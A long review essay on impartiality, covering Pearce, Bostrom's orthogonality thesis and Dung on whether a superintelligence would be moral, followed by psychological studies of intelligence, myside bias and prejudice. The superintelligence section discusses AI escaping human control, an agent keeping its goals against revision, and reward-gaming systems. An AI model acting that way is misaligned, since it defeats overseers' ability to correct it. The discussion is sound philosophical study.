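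Humanists may have a better reply, which is to point out how broad their view is. Figdor notes that they can claim it is the strongest position from which to oppose racism. A tribal instinct seems a strange explanation for a belief that ranks billions of foreigners equally with one's neighbours. Jaquet can respond that people favour whichever group the situation brings to mind, and that discussions of animal ethics make them think of themselves as humans. That may be true, but it makes his explanation hard to test, because tribalism could then account for almost any boundary after the fact.

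### Where concern for outsiders comes from

Belief in equal concern for strangers and animals also has causes. Kahane and Katia Vavova, responding to an earlier argument of Singer's, say that if evolution explains care for relatives, then concern for strangers is a reasoned extension of that care, and is suspect if that care is. Folke Tersman suggests that impartial intuitions may be a legacy of Christianity. Reputation might also have played a part, since people who are visibly kind to strangers may attract more friends and trading partners, and sincerely caring is one of the surest ways to seem kind.

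Cosker-Rowland replies that anyone can think of a possible origin for a belief, and that debunking the belief requires good reason to think it arose that way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that natural selection would not make people care about strangers for their own sake. If they are right, there is no evolutionary explanation to discredit an immediate conviction that one should not assault a stranger, or should feed one who is starving. Cosker-Rowland does not claim to know that they are right, but relies on their claim because the critics are willing to grant it. The point about reputation is a reason not to grant it, because natural selection could have favoured sincere concern for strangers if it brought enough benefits, whether or not strangers really matter.

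Concern for animals may be even more open to debunking. An adult's tenderness towards a puppy could be parental care directed at the wrong species, and a child's tenderness could come from picture books. The children in the boat studies are therefore not unbiased judges whose answers reveal what adults would think without tribalism.

Jaquet replies, much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer do, that people can also reach moral conclusions through general intelligence. On this view, someone who reasons that equal interests deserve equal weight is better placed than someone who just loves dogs. A humanist can also claim to have concluded through general intelligence that humans have a higher standing, but would then have to defend that conclusion by argument.

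Cosker-Rowland thinks that local debunking can discredit particular kinds of reasons but cannot decide between whole moral theories. The evidence about tribalism fits that limited role. It gives people grounds to distrust the thought that someone matters more simply for belonging to their own nation or species, but it does not establish how much weight a pig's interests should have.

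## Whether a superintelligent agent would be impartial

People may favour their own nation or species partly because they cannot fully take in what life is like for anyone else. If that were the whole explanation, an agent intelligent enough to do so would have no favourites. The philosopher David Pearce argues for a similar view of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. Critics answer that such an agent could understand everyone without caring about any of them.

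### Pearce's argument

Pearce thinks IQ tests measure only part of intelligence, because they ignore the ability to read other minds. *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* (2011), the abstract of one of his talks, asks how to correct the ethnocentric and anthropocentric biases in how people take other perspectives. Pearce gives a fuller argument in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), roughly as follows.

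1. Natural selection favoured egocentric, ethnocentric and anthropocentric biases. What Pearce calls the "egocentric delusion", the impression that the world centres on oneself, has helped animals reproduce for hundreds of millions of years.
2. These biases are failures to represent other minds adequately. Someone who disregards another creature's agony has failed to grasp an objective feature of the world.
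3. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would not have this limitation. It would understand every subjective viewpoint, and would know a person's thoughts and feelings better than that person does.
4. It therefore would not wantonly harm any sentient being.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that people are not justified in putting themselves first, whereas Pearce says that people who do so are making a mistake about the world. On his view, anyone who gives a stranger's pain little weight has misjudged the pain, so an agent that corrected all its misjudgements would no longer give strangers' pain little weight.

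Pearce thinks a superintelligent agent would no more favour humans than it would favour "Aryans". He doubts that it would want people to stay in their present form, given how they treat other animals. It might rearrange a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", which many people would regard as killing that person.

Pearce also exempts machines that lack consciousness. He believes digital computers have no experiences and doubts they ever will, because he suspects that a unified mind depends on quantum effects in the brain. He admits this is not a mainstream view. An unconscious machine could still be very powerful, and its programmers could have it fill the universe with bliss or misery, but the machine would have no insight into the difference. The superintelligence he has in mind is a genetically and technologically enhanced descendant of humans.

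*Artificial Persons* (2026) disputes the assumption that only conscious beings can care about justice. John Rawls held that a moral person has an effective desire to act from principles of justice. Some reasonable accounts of such a desire require sentience and others do not, and the paper argues that a political theory like Rawls's should not choose between them. If the paper is right, Pearce is too quick to say that an unconscious machine cannot care, though the paper gives no reason to expect that a highly intelligent machine would care.

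### Feeling someone else's pain

Pearce illustrates his third and fourth steps with mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else's. According to Pearce, a mirror-touch synaesthete who watches you cut yourself may feel a pain as sharp as yours. People who feel others' pain as their own can't casually hurt them. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a much broader version of this ability, covering thoughts and feelings as well as touch.

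If the shared pain is as strong as Pearce says, a mind built this way would have a powerful motive not to hurt others. But the motive comes from the observer's own pain, which even an egoist wants to stop. An egoist with the condition could stop it by helping the injured person, but also by looking away or taking a painkiller. A superintelligence that suffered along with every creature on Earth would have a very strong motive to switch off its ability to feel their pain. Pearce can reply that it would then no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence, but this does not explain why it would want to remain one.

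A reader, G. Gordon Worley III, raised a related objection to *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an online excerpt from Pearce's paper. Worley suggested that humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model others as they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might predict people in some other way, without feeling empathy for them. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) proposes that designers give a superintelligence a sense of self and a capacity for empathy. This proposal is easier to defend than Pearce's view because it doesn't assume that intelligence would produce empathy.

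A reply to Worley on the same page adds another premise, that a full-spectrum superintelligence would see through the ordinary belief that each person is a separate, lasting subject and so, if rational, would aim at the well-being of all sentient beings. This needs its own defence because, as with Parfit's argument about personal identity, an agent that gave up the ordinary belief might care less about its own future without caring more about anyone else.

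### Sociopaths who know that their victims suffer

Pearce himself raises the most obvious counterexample, which is that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but do not care. He replies that a mind can represent another mind more or less fully. A sociopath may grasp the formal properties of a victim's mind, such as what she believes and how she will react, without grasping what her suffering is like. Pearce thinks that "we're all quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a superintelligence, because ordinary people share this deficit to a lesser extent.

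A person who has never had a migraine probably underestimates how bad one is, but people who know a feeling firsthand don't always spare others from it. A man whose classmates bullied him may bully a colleague because he remembers how much it hurt. Cruel people often need an accurate idea of their victim's feelings to find the remark that will hurt most.

Some of Pearce's other observations add to this difficulty. He says human mind-reading evolved partly for scheming against rivals. He predicts most relationships would collapse if people could read one another's thoughts, because so many private thoughts are unkind. He also notes that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, can make people less friendly to outsiders by tying them more closely to their own group, so he wants to combine greater empathy with a more rational and inclusive idea of who counts as "us".

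Pearce could say that the bully's representation must also be incomplete, or he would stop. But if caring is the test of whether someone has fully represented a feeling, the claim that full representation leads to caring would be true by definition, and no case could count against it.

A more promising reply is that urgency is part of what pain is like, so anyone who represents a pain without its urgency has left something out. But one can represent something as urgent for someone else. A chess player may see exactly how badly her opponent needs to save his queen and become more determined to take it as a result. Pearce needs an argument that she is missing something, and that argument would have to resemble Nagel's and would face the same difficulties.

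Pearce's list of requirements for full-spectrum superintelligence also includes the ability to tell the important from the trivial, though he concedes that what matters is "hugely contentious". If an agent must count everyone's suffering equally to meet this requirement, Pearce has built impartiality into his definition of intelligence. Full-spectrum superintelligences would then be impartial, but an agent could be extraordinarily capable without being a full-spectrum superintelligence, like the unconscious machines he describes.

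### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Other philosophers define intelligence without referring to what an agent cares about. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. Under his orthogonality thesis, even a superintelligence could therefore have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

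There are a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. He does not claim that intelligent agents usually have bad goals, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from this modest claim to stronger ones and may overestimate the danger of hostile AI as a result. The thesis is equally consistent with a superintelligence that gives everyone's good a weight of 1 and one that gives everyone else's good a weight of 0.

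Bostrom also doesn't need to claim that bad goals are rational. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man might still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it. Likewise, even if Nagel had shown that egoism is irrational, an egoist could still be superintelligent.

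However, a machine that cares only about paperclips is not an egoist. It gives no weight to anyone's well-being, including its own if it has any, and would protect itself only to make more paperclips. It has no egocentric or ethnocentric bias and no special fondness for humans. An agent can therefore lack all the biases on Pearce's list and still treat everyone as raw material, so removing bias is not enough to produce benevolence.

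*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip machine highly unrealistic, because they assume that the reasoning used to achieve goals is completely separate from the values used to select them. This may be a good reason to think such machines are unlikely, particularly if they develop as animals did, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that they are possible. Even if reasoning and values did evolve together, that would not help Pearce much, since the values that evolved in humans include a strong preference for themselves and their children.

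### Whether an intelligent agent would revise bad goals

People sometimes give up goals after thinking about them, so one might expect a superintelligence to do the same. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use this point against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think the two premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence like a person's to escape human control, including the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal.

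Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the standard argument, this machine can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing all humans, but it cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this limit arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and may let the child win. They think an intellect far beyond the adult's should be able to think as broadly.

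Müller and Cannon do not claim that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical. They also don't assume that ethical reflection would favour humans, since they think there are some arguments that human extinction would be for the best. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument against their criticism.

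In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably question its goals. It might answer moral questions better than anyone ever has and write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, that goal gives it no reason to adopt a better one. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team, so his present goal gives him a reason to keep it.

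The same reasoning applies to the weight an agent gives to others. Suppose an agent gives strangers a weight of 0.2 and will have many chances to give up 10 units of well-being so that a stranger gains 30. By its present weight, each act of help is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4. Changing its weight to 1 would make it help every time, so it has a reason not to change. An agent with a weight of 1 would value each act at 30 − 10 = 20, so it would have a stronger reason not to let its weight fall to 0.2. Dung's argument thus suggests that a superintelligence would tend to keep whatever weight it started with, whether high or low.

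Bostrom lists some cases in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals. It might want to become compassionate, and changing its goals would satisfy that desire. It might also make keeping its promises a final goal if others could inspect its goals and would refuse to deal with it otherwise. The latter could make even an egoist less egoistic, but only towards those with something to offer in return, which excludes most animals.

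If Dung is right, why do people revise their final goals? He replies that people's truly basic goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers act on something they care about more than food. His other reply, that AI systems may be different from humans, is more convincing. Bostrom adds that people may let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A person who starts giving to strangers after long reflection may be finding out what she already cared about, while a machine with one precise goal would have nothing similar to find out.

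Dung also draws on reinforcement learning, in which engineers train an AI system to collect as much of a chosen reward as possible. The reward can be almost anything. Systems trained on video games have learned to go in circles indefinitely because this earned points, even though the game wasn't meant to be played that way. But a superintelligence would need to be good at a wide range of real tasks, and Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce such broad ability.

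Critics of the orthogonality thesis might find better support in a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung discusses. Railton suggests that the ability to respond to moral considerations develops together with the ability to learn about the world, so a system could not easily acquire one without the other. This would not refute the thesis, but it would make a superintelligence indifferent to moral considerations less likely. Dung replies that sensitivity to moral considerations is still an ability, and that critics have to show that some abilities require particular goals.

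### If moral judgements motivate

Dung's answer assumes that an agent can judge that it ought to do something and have no motivation to do it. Motivational internalists think this is impossible because, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains, they hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least some motivation to act on it. Motivational externalists deny that the link is necessary.

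Moral realism and internalism together support the argument that a superintelligence would have to be moral. If there are objective moral truths that intelligent beings can discover, a superintelligence would presumably discover them. If internalism is also true, the superintelligence would be motivated to act on them.

These premises are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

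Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, and a much stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh a moral judgement that supplies only some motivation.

Dung grants strong internalism but still rejects the conclusion. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but are unmoved by it. A professor of ethics, for example, could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, but would say that he isn't making a genuine moral judgement when he calls something wrong, perhaps because he is just reporting what other people call wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would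 conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

A realist could answer that this machine doesn't really know that killing is wrong, and so isn't superintelligent about morality. Pearce similarly claims that a sociopath doesn't fully represent suffering. In both cases, the philosopher refuses to say that an agent that doesn't care has knowledge, but the agent is still just as good at predicting people and carrying out its plans.

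*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. It gives this only "a decent chance", because nobody knows for certain what the objective values are or how anyone discovers them. Dung's reply could also still hold, because an AI that knew all about morality without caring about it might not count as a genuine moral agent.

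*Meta-ethics and AI* suggests that an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral judgements even if those judgements do not motivate it by themselves. This seems possible, but the AI would need some goal that led it to make the commitment.

Even if a superintelligence had to be moral, it would be impartial only if morality requires impartiality. If Scheffler is right that relationships give people special reasons to help those close to them, a perfectly moral superintelligence with friends might put them first.

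### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring moral improvement. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all. In the five main studies, British adults recruited online read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI.

In one study, 695 participants read about a person named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI, described as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They rated the more intelligent agents as more moral. In another study, with 739 participants, some read that a pill had raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or that an advance in machine learning had done the same for OmegaAI. On a scale from 1 to 7, Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

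These participants might have meant only that a cleverer agent would know more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore ran two more studies that defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting bad outcomes, and about moral motivation, which covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair and impartial.

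In the study that raised the agent's intelligence (362 participants), ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and by a similar amount for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. So participants expected intelligence to improve both moral knowledge and moral motivation, but knowledge more.

The last study asked 365 participants directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait. They again expected moral competence and moral motivation to increase in both the man and the machine. They also expected the agent to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, which makes sense if they thought it would probably mean well but could do more damage if it didn't.

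Ratings of moral motivation may have risen partly because participants thought an AI of very low intelligence was too simple to care about anything, and so imagined a machine acquiring motives for the first time. Their answers don't show that they would expect an already capable machine to become kinder as it became more intelligent. Myers and Everett also averaged the fairness question with two others to measure moral motivation, so the results don't isolate beliefs about impartiality.

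The studies are evidence about what people believe, not about whether the belief is correct. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree more with human moral views, but they attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. Someone who attributes the agreement to the systems' intelligence instead could keep trusting more capable systems even if developers stopped that training.

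## Studies comparing people of higher and lower cognitive ability

Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral. Psychologists can test a version of this expectation by measuring people's cognitive ability and how strongly they favour their own opinions, group or species. People with higher ability avoid some reasoning errors more often, but there is little sign that they favour their own opinions less. They seem to differ from other people more in whom they are prejudiced against than in how prejudiced they are.

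### Myside bias and intelligence

In 2013 the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on intelligence and myside bias, the habit of favouring one's prior opinions. They concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. This was surprising because people who do well on one mental task usually do well on others.

David Perkins and colleagues provided the earliest evidence by asking people to list arguments about an issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less strongly related to how many they produced against their own position. Toplak and Stanovich later asked students to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of their university education. The students wrote more arguments for the side they already favoured, and the size of this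 imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.

Paul Klaczynski and colleagues measured the quality of people's reasoning separately from its bias. They gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some with conclusions the reader agreed with and some with conclusions the reader rejected. People with higher verbal ability criticised both kinds better, but they were just as inclined as people with lower verbal ability to treat the unwelcome experiments more harshly. Suppose one reader finds one flaw in a welcome experiment and three in an unwelcome one, while a more able reader finds three and five. The more able reader reasons better about both, but each reader finds two more flaws in the unwelcome experiment.

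Stanovich and West also looked at beliefs that suit people's habits or loyalties. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept that alcohol is harmful. George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. The researchers found such a bias on 15 policy positions, then divided their large student sample into higher- and lower-ability groups. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of the 15 positions.

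### The dangerous car

Stanovich and West's best-known experiment on myside bias measures something closer to ethnocentric bias. They told one group of American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told a second group the same about the Ford Explorer, the American car that the figure actually described, and asked whether Germany should ban it.

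| Question | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Each student saw only one version, so nobody could notice that their answer depended on whose car it was. Students above the median in cognitive ability were just as likely to show the bias as students below it.

The gap has several possible explanations. The students may have given less weight to foreigners, either by caring more about the Americans a German car would kill than about the Germans an Explorer would kill, or by caring more about an American manufacturer's sales than a German one's. Or they may have doubted that a car they saw every day could be so dangerous, which would be an error of belief. Also, only one of the two versions named a familiar model. The experiment is good evidence that higher ability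 did not reduce the inconsistency between the two groups' answers, but it can't show how much of it came from caring less about foreigners.

### When ability does help

Higher cognitive ability does reduce bias on some tasks. For example, the premises "all things that are smoked are good for the health" and "cigarettes are smoked" logically imply that cigarettes are good for the health. Many people reject this inference because they know the conclusion is false, an error psychologists call belief bias. People with higher cognitive ability make this error less often.

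Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the difference to the instructions. In the logic task, researchers stress that participants must assume the premises are true even if they seem false, so participants know to set their own opinions aside. Doing so takes mental effort, and people with higher ability have more capacity for it. Researchers gave no such instruction in the car experiment or the argument-writing tasks. On this account, intelligence helps people suppress an opinion once they know they should, but doesn't make them better at noticing when they should.

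This account seems plausible, and it suggests that more able people would make better jurors, since judges explicitly tell jurors to put their prior opinions aside. But Stanovich and colleagues point out that people rarely get such instructions outside a courtroom. A manager sharing out bonuses, for example, usually has to notice for herself that she remembers her own work better than her colleagues'.

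In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) use these findings to argue that rationality and intelligence differ. They define rationality as acting effectively on one's goals and believing what the evidence supports. Intelligence tests don't measure this directly, though they might still predict it. Stanovich and West report correlations (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association) of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on various tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. For myside bias the correlation is close to 0, and they say that students with higher IQs are no less likely to process information from an egocentric perspective.

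### Student samples and later studies

Most of these participants were university students, whose ability varies less than that of the general population, and this makes correlations look smaller. If ability and freedom from bias correlated at 0.30 in the whole population, and students' ability scores were 60% as spread out, the correlation among students would be about 0.19. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that several of the correlations they found were zero. A narrow range of ability is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship in study after study, though it could have hidden a weak one.

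Later researchers have tested broader samples, often measuring people's numerical ability and showing them politically charged data. Suppose a supporter of gun control sees these invented figures about cities that did and did not ban concealed handguns.

| Cities | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share in which crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Without a ban | 90 | 30 | 75% |

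At a quick glance, the ban seems to have worked, because 200 is the largest number in the table. Participants in such experiments don't see the last column, but anyone who works out its percentages will find that crime fell more often in cities without a ban. A supporter of gun control has a motive to stop at the quick answer, while an opponent has a motive to keep calculating.

An influential theory holds that people who are good at analytical reasoning use it to defend their political identity, and so become more polarised on charged issues rather than more accurate. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested the main evidence for this theory on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants read a data table more accurately when the correct answer suited their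 politics. More numerate participants read it more accurately whether or not the answer suited them, but they were no more or less partisan. Klaczynski found much the same with verbal ability.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports a more mixed result. Participants judged two fictitious studies about the climate, and more numerate participants treated the two more equally. But the statistics were inconclusive on whether numeracy reduced how far people's attitudes biased them towards the answer they preferred, so that result neither supports nor undermines Stanovich's conclusion.

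Besides intelligence, psychologists have studied actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for and consider evidence against one's own beliefs. They measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements about how one should treat evidence. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, which reviews conflicting findings on thinking styles, notes very low or non-existent correlations between open-mindedness and myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when evaluating information. People may sincerely agree that one should consider opposing evidence and still fail to do it.

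In *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) question whether the bias is a fault. In three studies, people who scored higher on intellectual humility, open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking showed more myside bias, but also evaluated arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that the bias can reflect careful earlier thought. For example, a doctor who has read hundreds of vaccine trials is right to expect a mistake in a leaflet against vaccination, and to read it more critically than one in favour.

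This is a fair objection to treating every imbalance as irrational, although the evidence for it so far comes from a short conference abstract. It applies best to opinions that people formed by considering evidence. It is a weaker defense of the students in the car experiment, because no amount of earlier thought would show that a car is less dangerous to Germans than to Americans.

### The bias blind spot

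People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Researchers measure it by describing a bias and asking participants how much they show it and how much the average person does. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked 653 Canadians and Americans such questions in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). Participants rated themselves as less biased than the average person on every item, including those closest to egocentric and ethnocentric bias.

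| Bias | Average rating of oneself | Average rating of the average respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving bias | 4.05 | 4.78 |
| Self-interest bias | 4.66 | 5.08 |
| Favouring one's own group | 3.98 | 4.48 |

In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They found a larger blind spot in people with higher self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and in people who scored higher on open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking. Participants also did tasks that measured the biases themselves, and those with larger blind spots were generally no less biased.

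The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote about this research in the *New Yorker* under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objects that he turned the finding into a claim that intelligent people are more prone to bias in general. West and colleagues had written that most biases psychologists study weaken as ability rises, and that the blind spot is an exception.

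The evidence for this exception is mixed. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found in 2015 that the bias blind spot was unrelated to verbal SAT scores and slightly smaller in people with higher maths scores. They asked only about social and motivational biases, whereas West and colleagues had asked about errors of reasoning. In both studies, participants reported their own scores, and people who exaggerate their scores might also underestimate their biases.

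Mandel and colleagues therefore gave participants an actual ability test. In their first experiment and in a second with 404 people, ability correlated with the blind spot at 0.20, so people with higher ability had a somewhat larger one. But the reason differed between the experiments. In the first, higher-ability participants rated themselves as less biased than lower-ability participants rated themselves, while both rated the average respondent similarly. In the second, the two groups rated themselves about the same, but higher-ability participants rated the average respondent as more biased. If higher ability had a single, stable effect on how people see themselves, the two experiments should have agreed.

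The second experiment also tested whether people with higher ability are right to think they are less biased. They were less biased on three reasoning tasks, including a test of belief bias. Ability made no significant difference to self-serving bias, yet the blind spot for that bias was one of the largest. If these results hold up, people with higher ability are justified in trusting themselves more on a logic problem, but not when their own interests are at stake.

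Mandel and colleagues suspect that part of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask about it. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias, so they reasonably conclude that the average respondent shows it, but they learn nothing about themselves in particular. Consistent with this, participants' ratings of themselves varied more than their ratings of others. The difference between the ratings may therefore exaggerate how blind people are to their own biases.

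### Prejudice against other groups

In 2015 Emma Onraet and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 23 studies of cognitive ability and prejudice, with 27,011 participants. People with higher ability expressed somewhat less prejudice, with an average correlation of −0.19. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size means that about 56% of people with above-average ability are less prejudiced than average, compared with about 44% of people with below-average ability.

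Studies of prejudice have mostly covered groups such as ethnic minorities, immigrants and gay people. In 2016 Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford examined a wider range of groups, using a representative survey of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability expressed more dislike of groups that Americans see as liberal, unconventional and not chosen by their members. People with higher ability expressed more dislike of groups seen as conservative, conventional and chosen, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. Overall, people with lower and higher ability were about equally biased.

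A later analysis of two nationally representative American surveys, with 9,035 respondents, supports this. People with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards groups on the other side of politics and more favouritism towards groups on their own, especially among liberals. The same researchers found no such relationship with cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. A well-known test question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 pence, but the right answer is 5 pence.

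Disliking fundamentalists is arguably different from disliking an ethnic minority, because people choose their religious and political views and can reasonably be judged by them. But this difference would show at most that people with higher ability have better reasons for their dislikes, not that they are more impartial. The surveys also measured feelings towards groups, not what people would give up to help them. Someone can dislike a group without giving its members' interests less weight. A doctor may dislike the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, and still treat its members' pain as carefully as anyone else's.

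In 2016, Geoffrey Wodtke studied how white Americans' verbal ability related to their attitudes to race. Those with higher ability were less likely to express prejudice against Black people and more likely to support racial equality in principle, but they were no more likely to support a variety of policies meant to reduce racial inequality. Wodtke took this as support for the view that members of a dominant group use their ability to defend their position in a more refined way, rejecting open bigotry but leaving the group's advantages intact.

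Someone may want racial equality but oppose a policy meant to promote it because they think it won't work, or because they object to government intervention of any kind. Opposing such a policy therefore doesn't always mean giving little weight to the people it would help. Still, if higher ability led people to give more weight to members of other races, we would expect it to increase support for these policies at least somewhat. Wodtke found no such increase, which suggests that the difference in stated principles exaggerates the difference in what people are prepared to do.

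### Learning stereotypes and unlearning them

Cognitive ability may also help people acquire prejudice. Stereotypes are generalisations about groups, and people have to notice a pattern before they can generalise from it. In 2017 David Lick, Jonathan Freeman and a colleague published six online experiments, with 1,257 participants, on whether people who detect patterns well also form stereotypes quickly. The World Economic Forum's *Why being intelligent could mean you're more prone to making stereotypical judgements* describes the experiments.

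In one study, participants saw men's faces with descriptions of things the men had done, such as sending flowers to a sick person or jeering at a homeless one. The researchers paired most of the faces that had one kind of nose, wide for some participants and narrow for others, with unkind acts. Participants then played a game in which they decided how much money to give a partner, who could split it between the two of them in any way. An avatar with a slightly wide or slightly narrow nose represented the partner. Participants who were better at detecting patterns gave less money to avatars with the nose type they had seen paired with unkind acts, although the avatars had no apparent connection with the men in the pictures.

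The participants were probably reacting to how they expected the partner to behave, not to how much they cared about the partner's interests. Someone who expects a partner to keep all the money has a selfish reason to hand over less, but an impartial person might also hold back. The experiment therefore shows that better pattern detectors formed a misjudgement more quickly. The same skill also helped them correct misjudgements. In another experiment, after participants saw examples that contradicted common gender stereotypes, such as women in authority, the better pattern detectors' stereotypes weakened more.

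If the finding applies outside the laboratory, the effect of ability on prejudice depends on what people encounter. More intelligent people would learn a stereotype faster if they grew up hearing unflattering stories about a minority, and would drop it faster if they met many counterexamples. This could help explain why the relationship between ability and prejudice varies with the target group. Wodtke also found that the link between verbal ability and racial tolerance emerged only slowly over successive generations. If reasoning always pushed people towards impartiality, the link should have appeared in the older generations too.

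### Concern for strangers

People who aren't prejudiced against foreigners may still do nothing to help them. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. Effective altruists reported giving 15.5% of their income to charity, and organ donors 10.5%.

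Effective altruists enjoyed difficult thinking more than the general public did, and they did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and on a broader set of reasoning tasks. Organ donors did worse than the public on the puzzles but better on the broader tasks, and stood out mainly for their empathy. Both groups were more impartial than the public. They agreed more that one should help people regardless of how close they are. They were also more generous in a task where participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who could be anyone from a close friend to a stranger. Organ donors were more generous in this task than effective altruists.

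The money task measures almost directly how much weight people give to others, if the money is worth the same to each person. The organ donors' results show that people can give strangers a very high weight without being unusually good at the puzzles. This is evidence that impartiality doesn't require exceptional reasoning ability, but it doesn't settle whether such ability helps.

Law and colleagues also looked for relationships within each group, using one combined score for reasoning and another for empathy. Effective altruists with higher reasoning scores had more impartial attitudes. Among the general public, reasoning did not significantly predict impartial attitudes after controlling for empathy, but empathy did predict them after controlling for reasoning. Empathy was also more strongly linked to impartial attitudes among members of the public with higher reasoning scores. Perhaps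 empathy makes people care about suffering, and reasoning extends that concern to strangers by helping people see that strangers suffer in similar ways. The results are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

Among both effective altruists and the general public, people with higher reasoning scores reported giving a smaller share of their income to charity. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money. Other possible explanations are that good reasoners earn more or report their donations more accurately.

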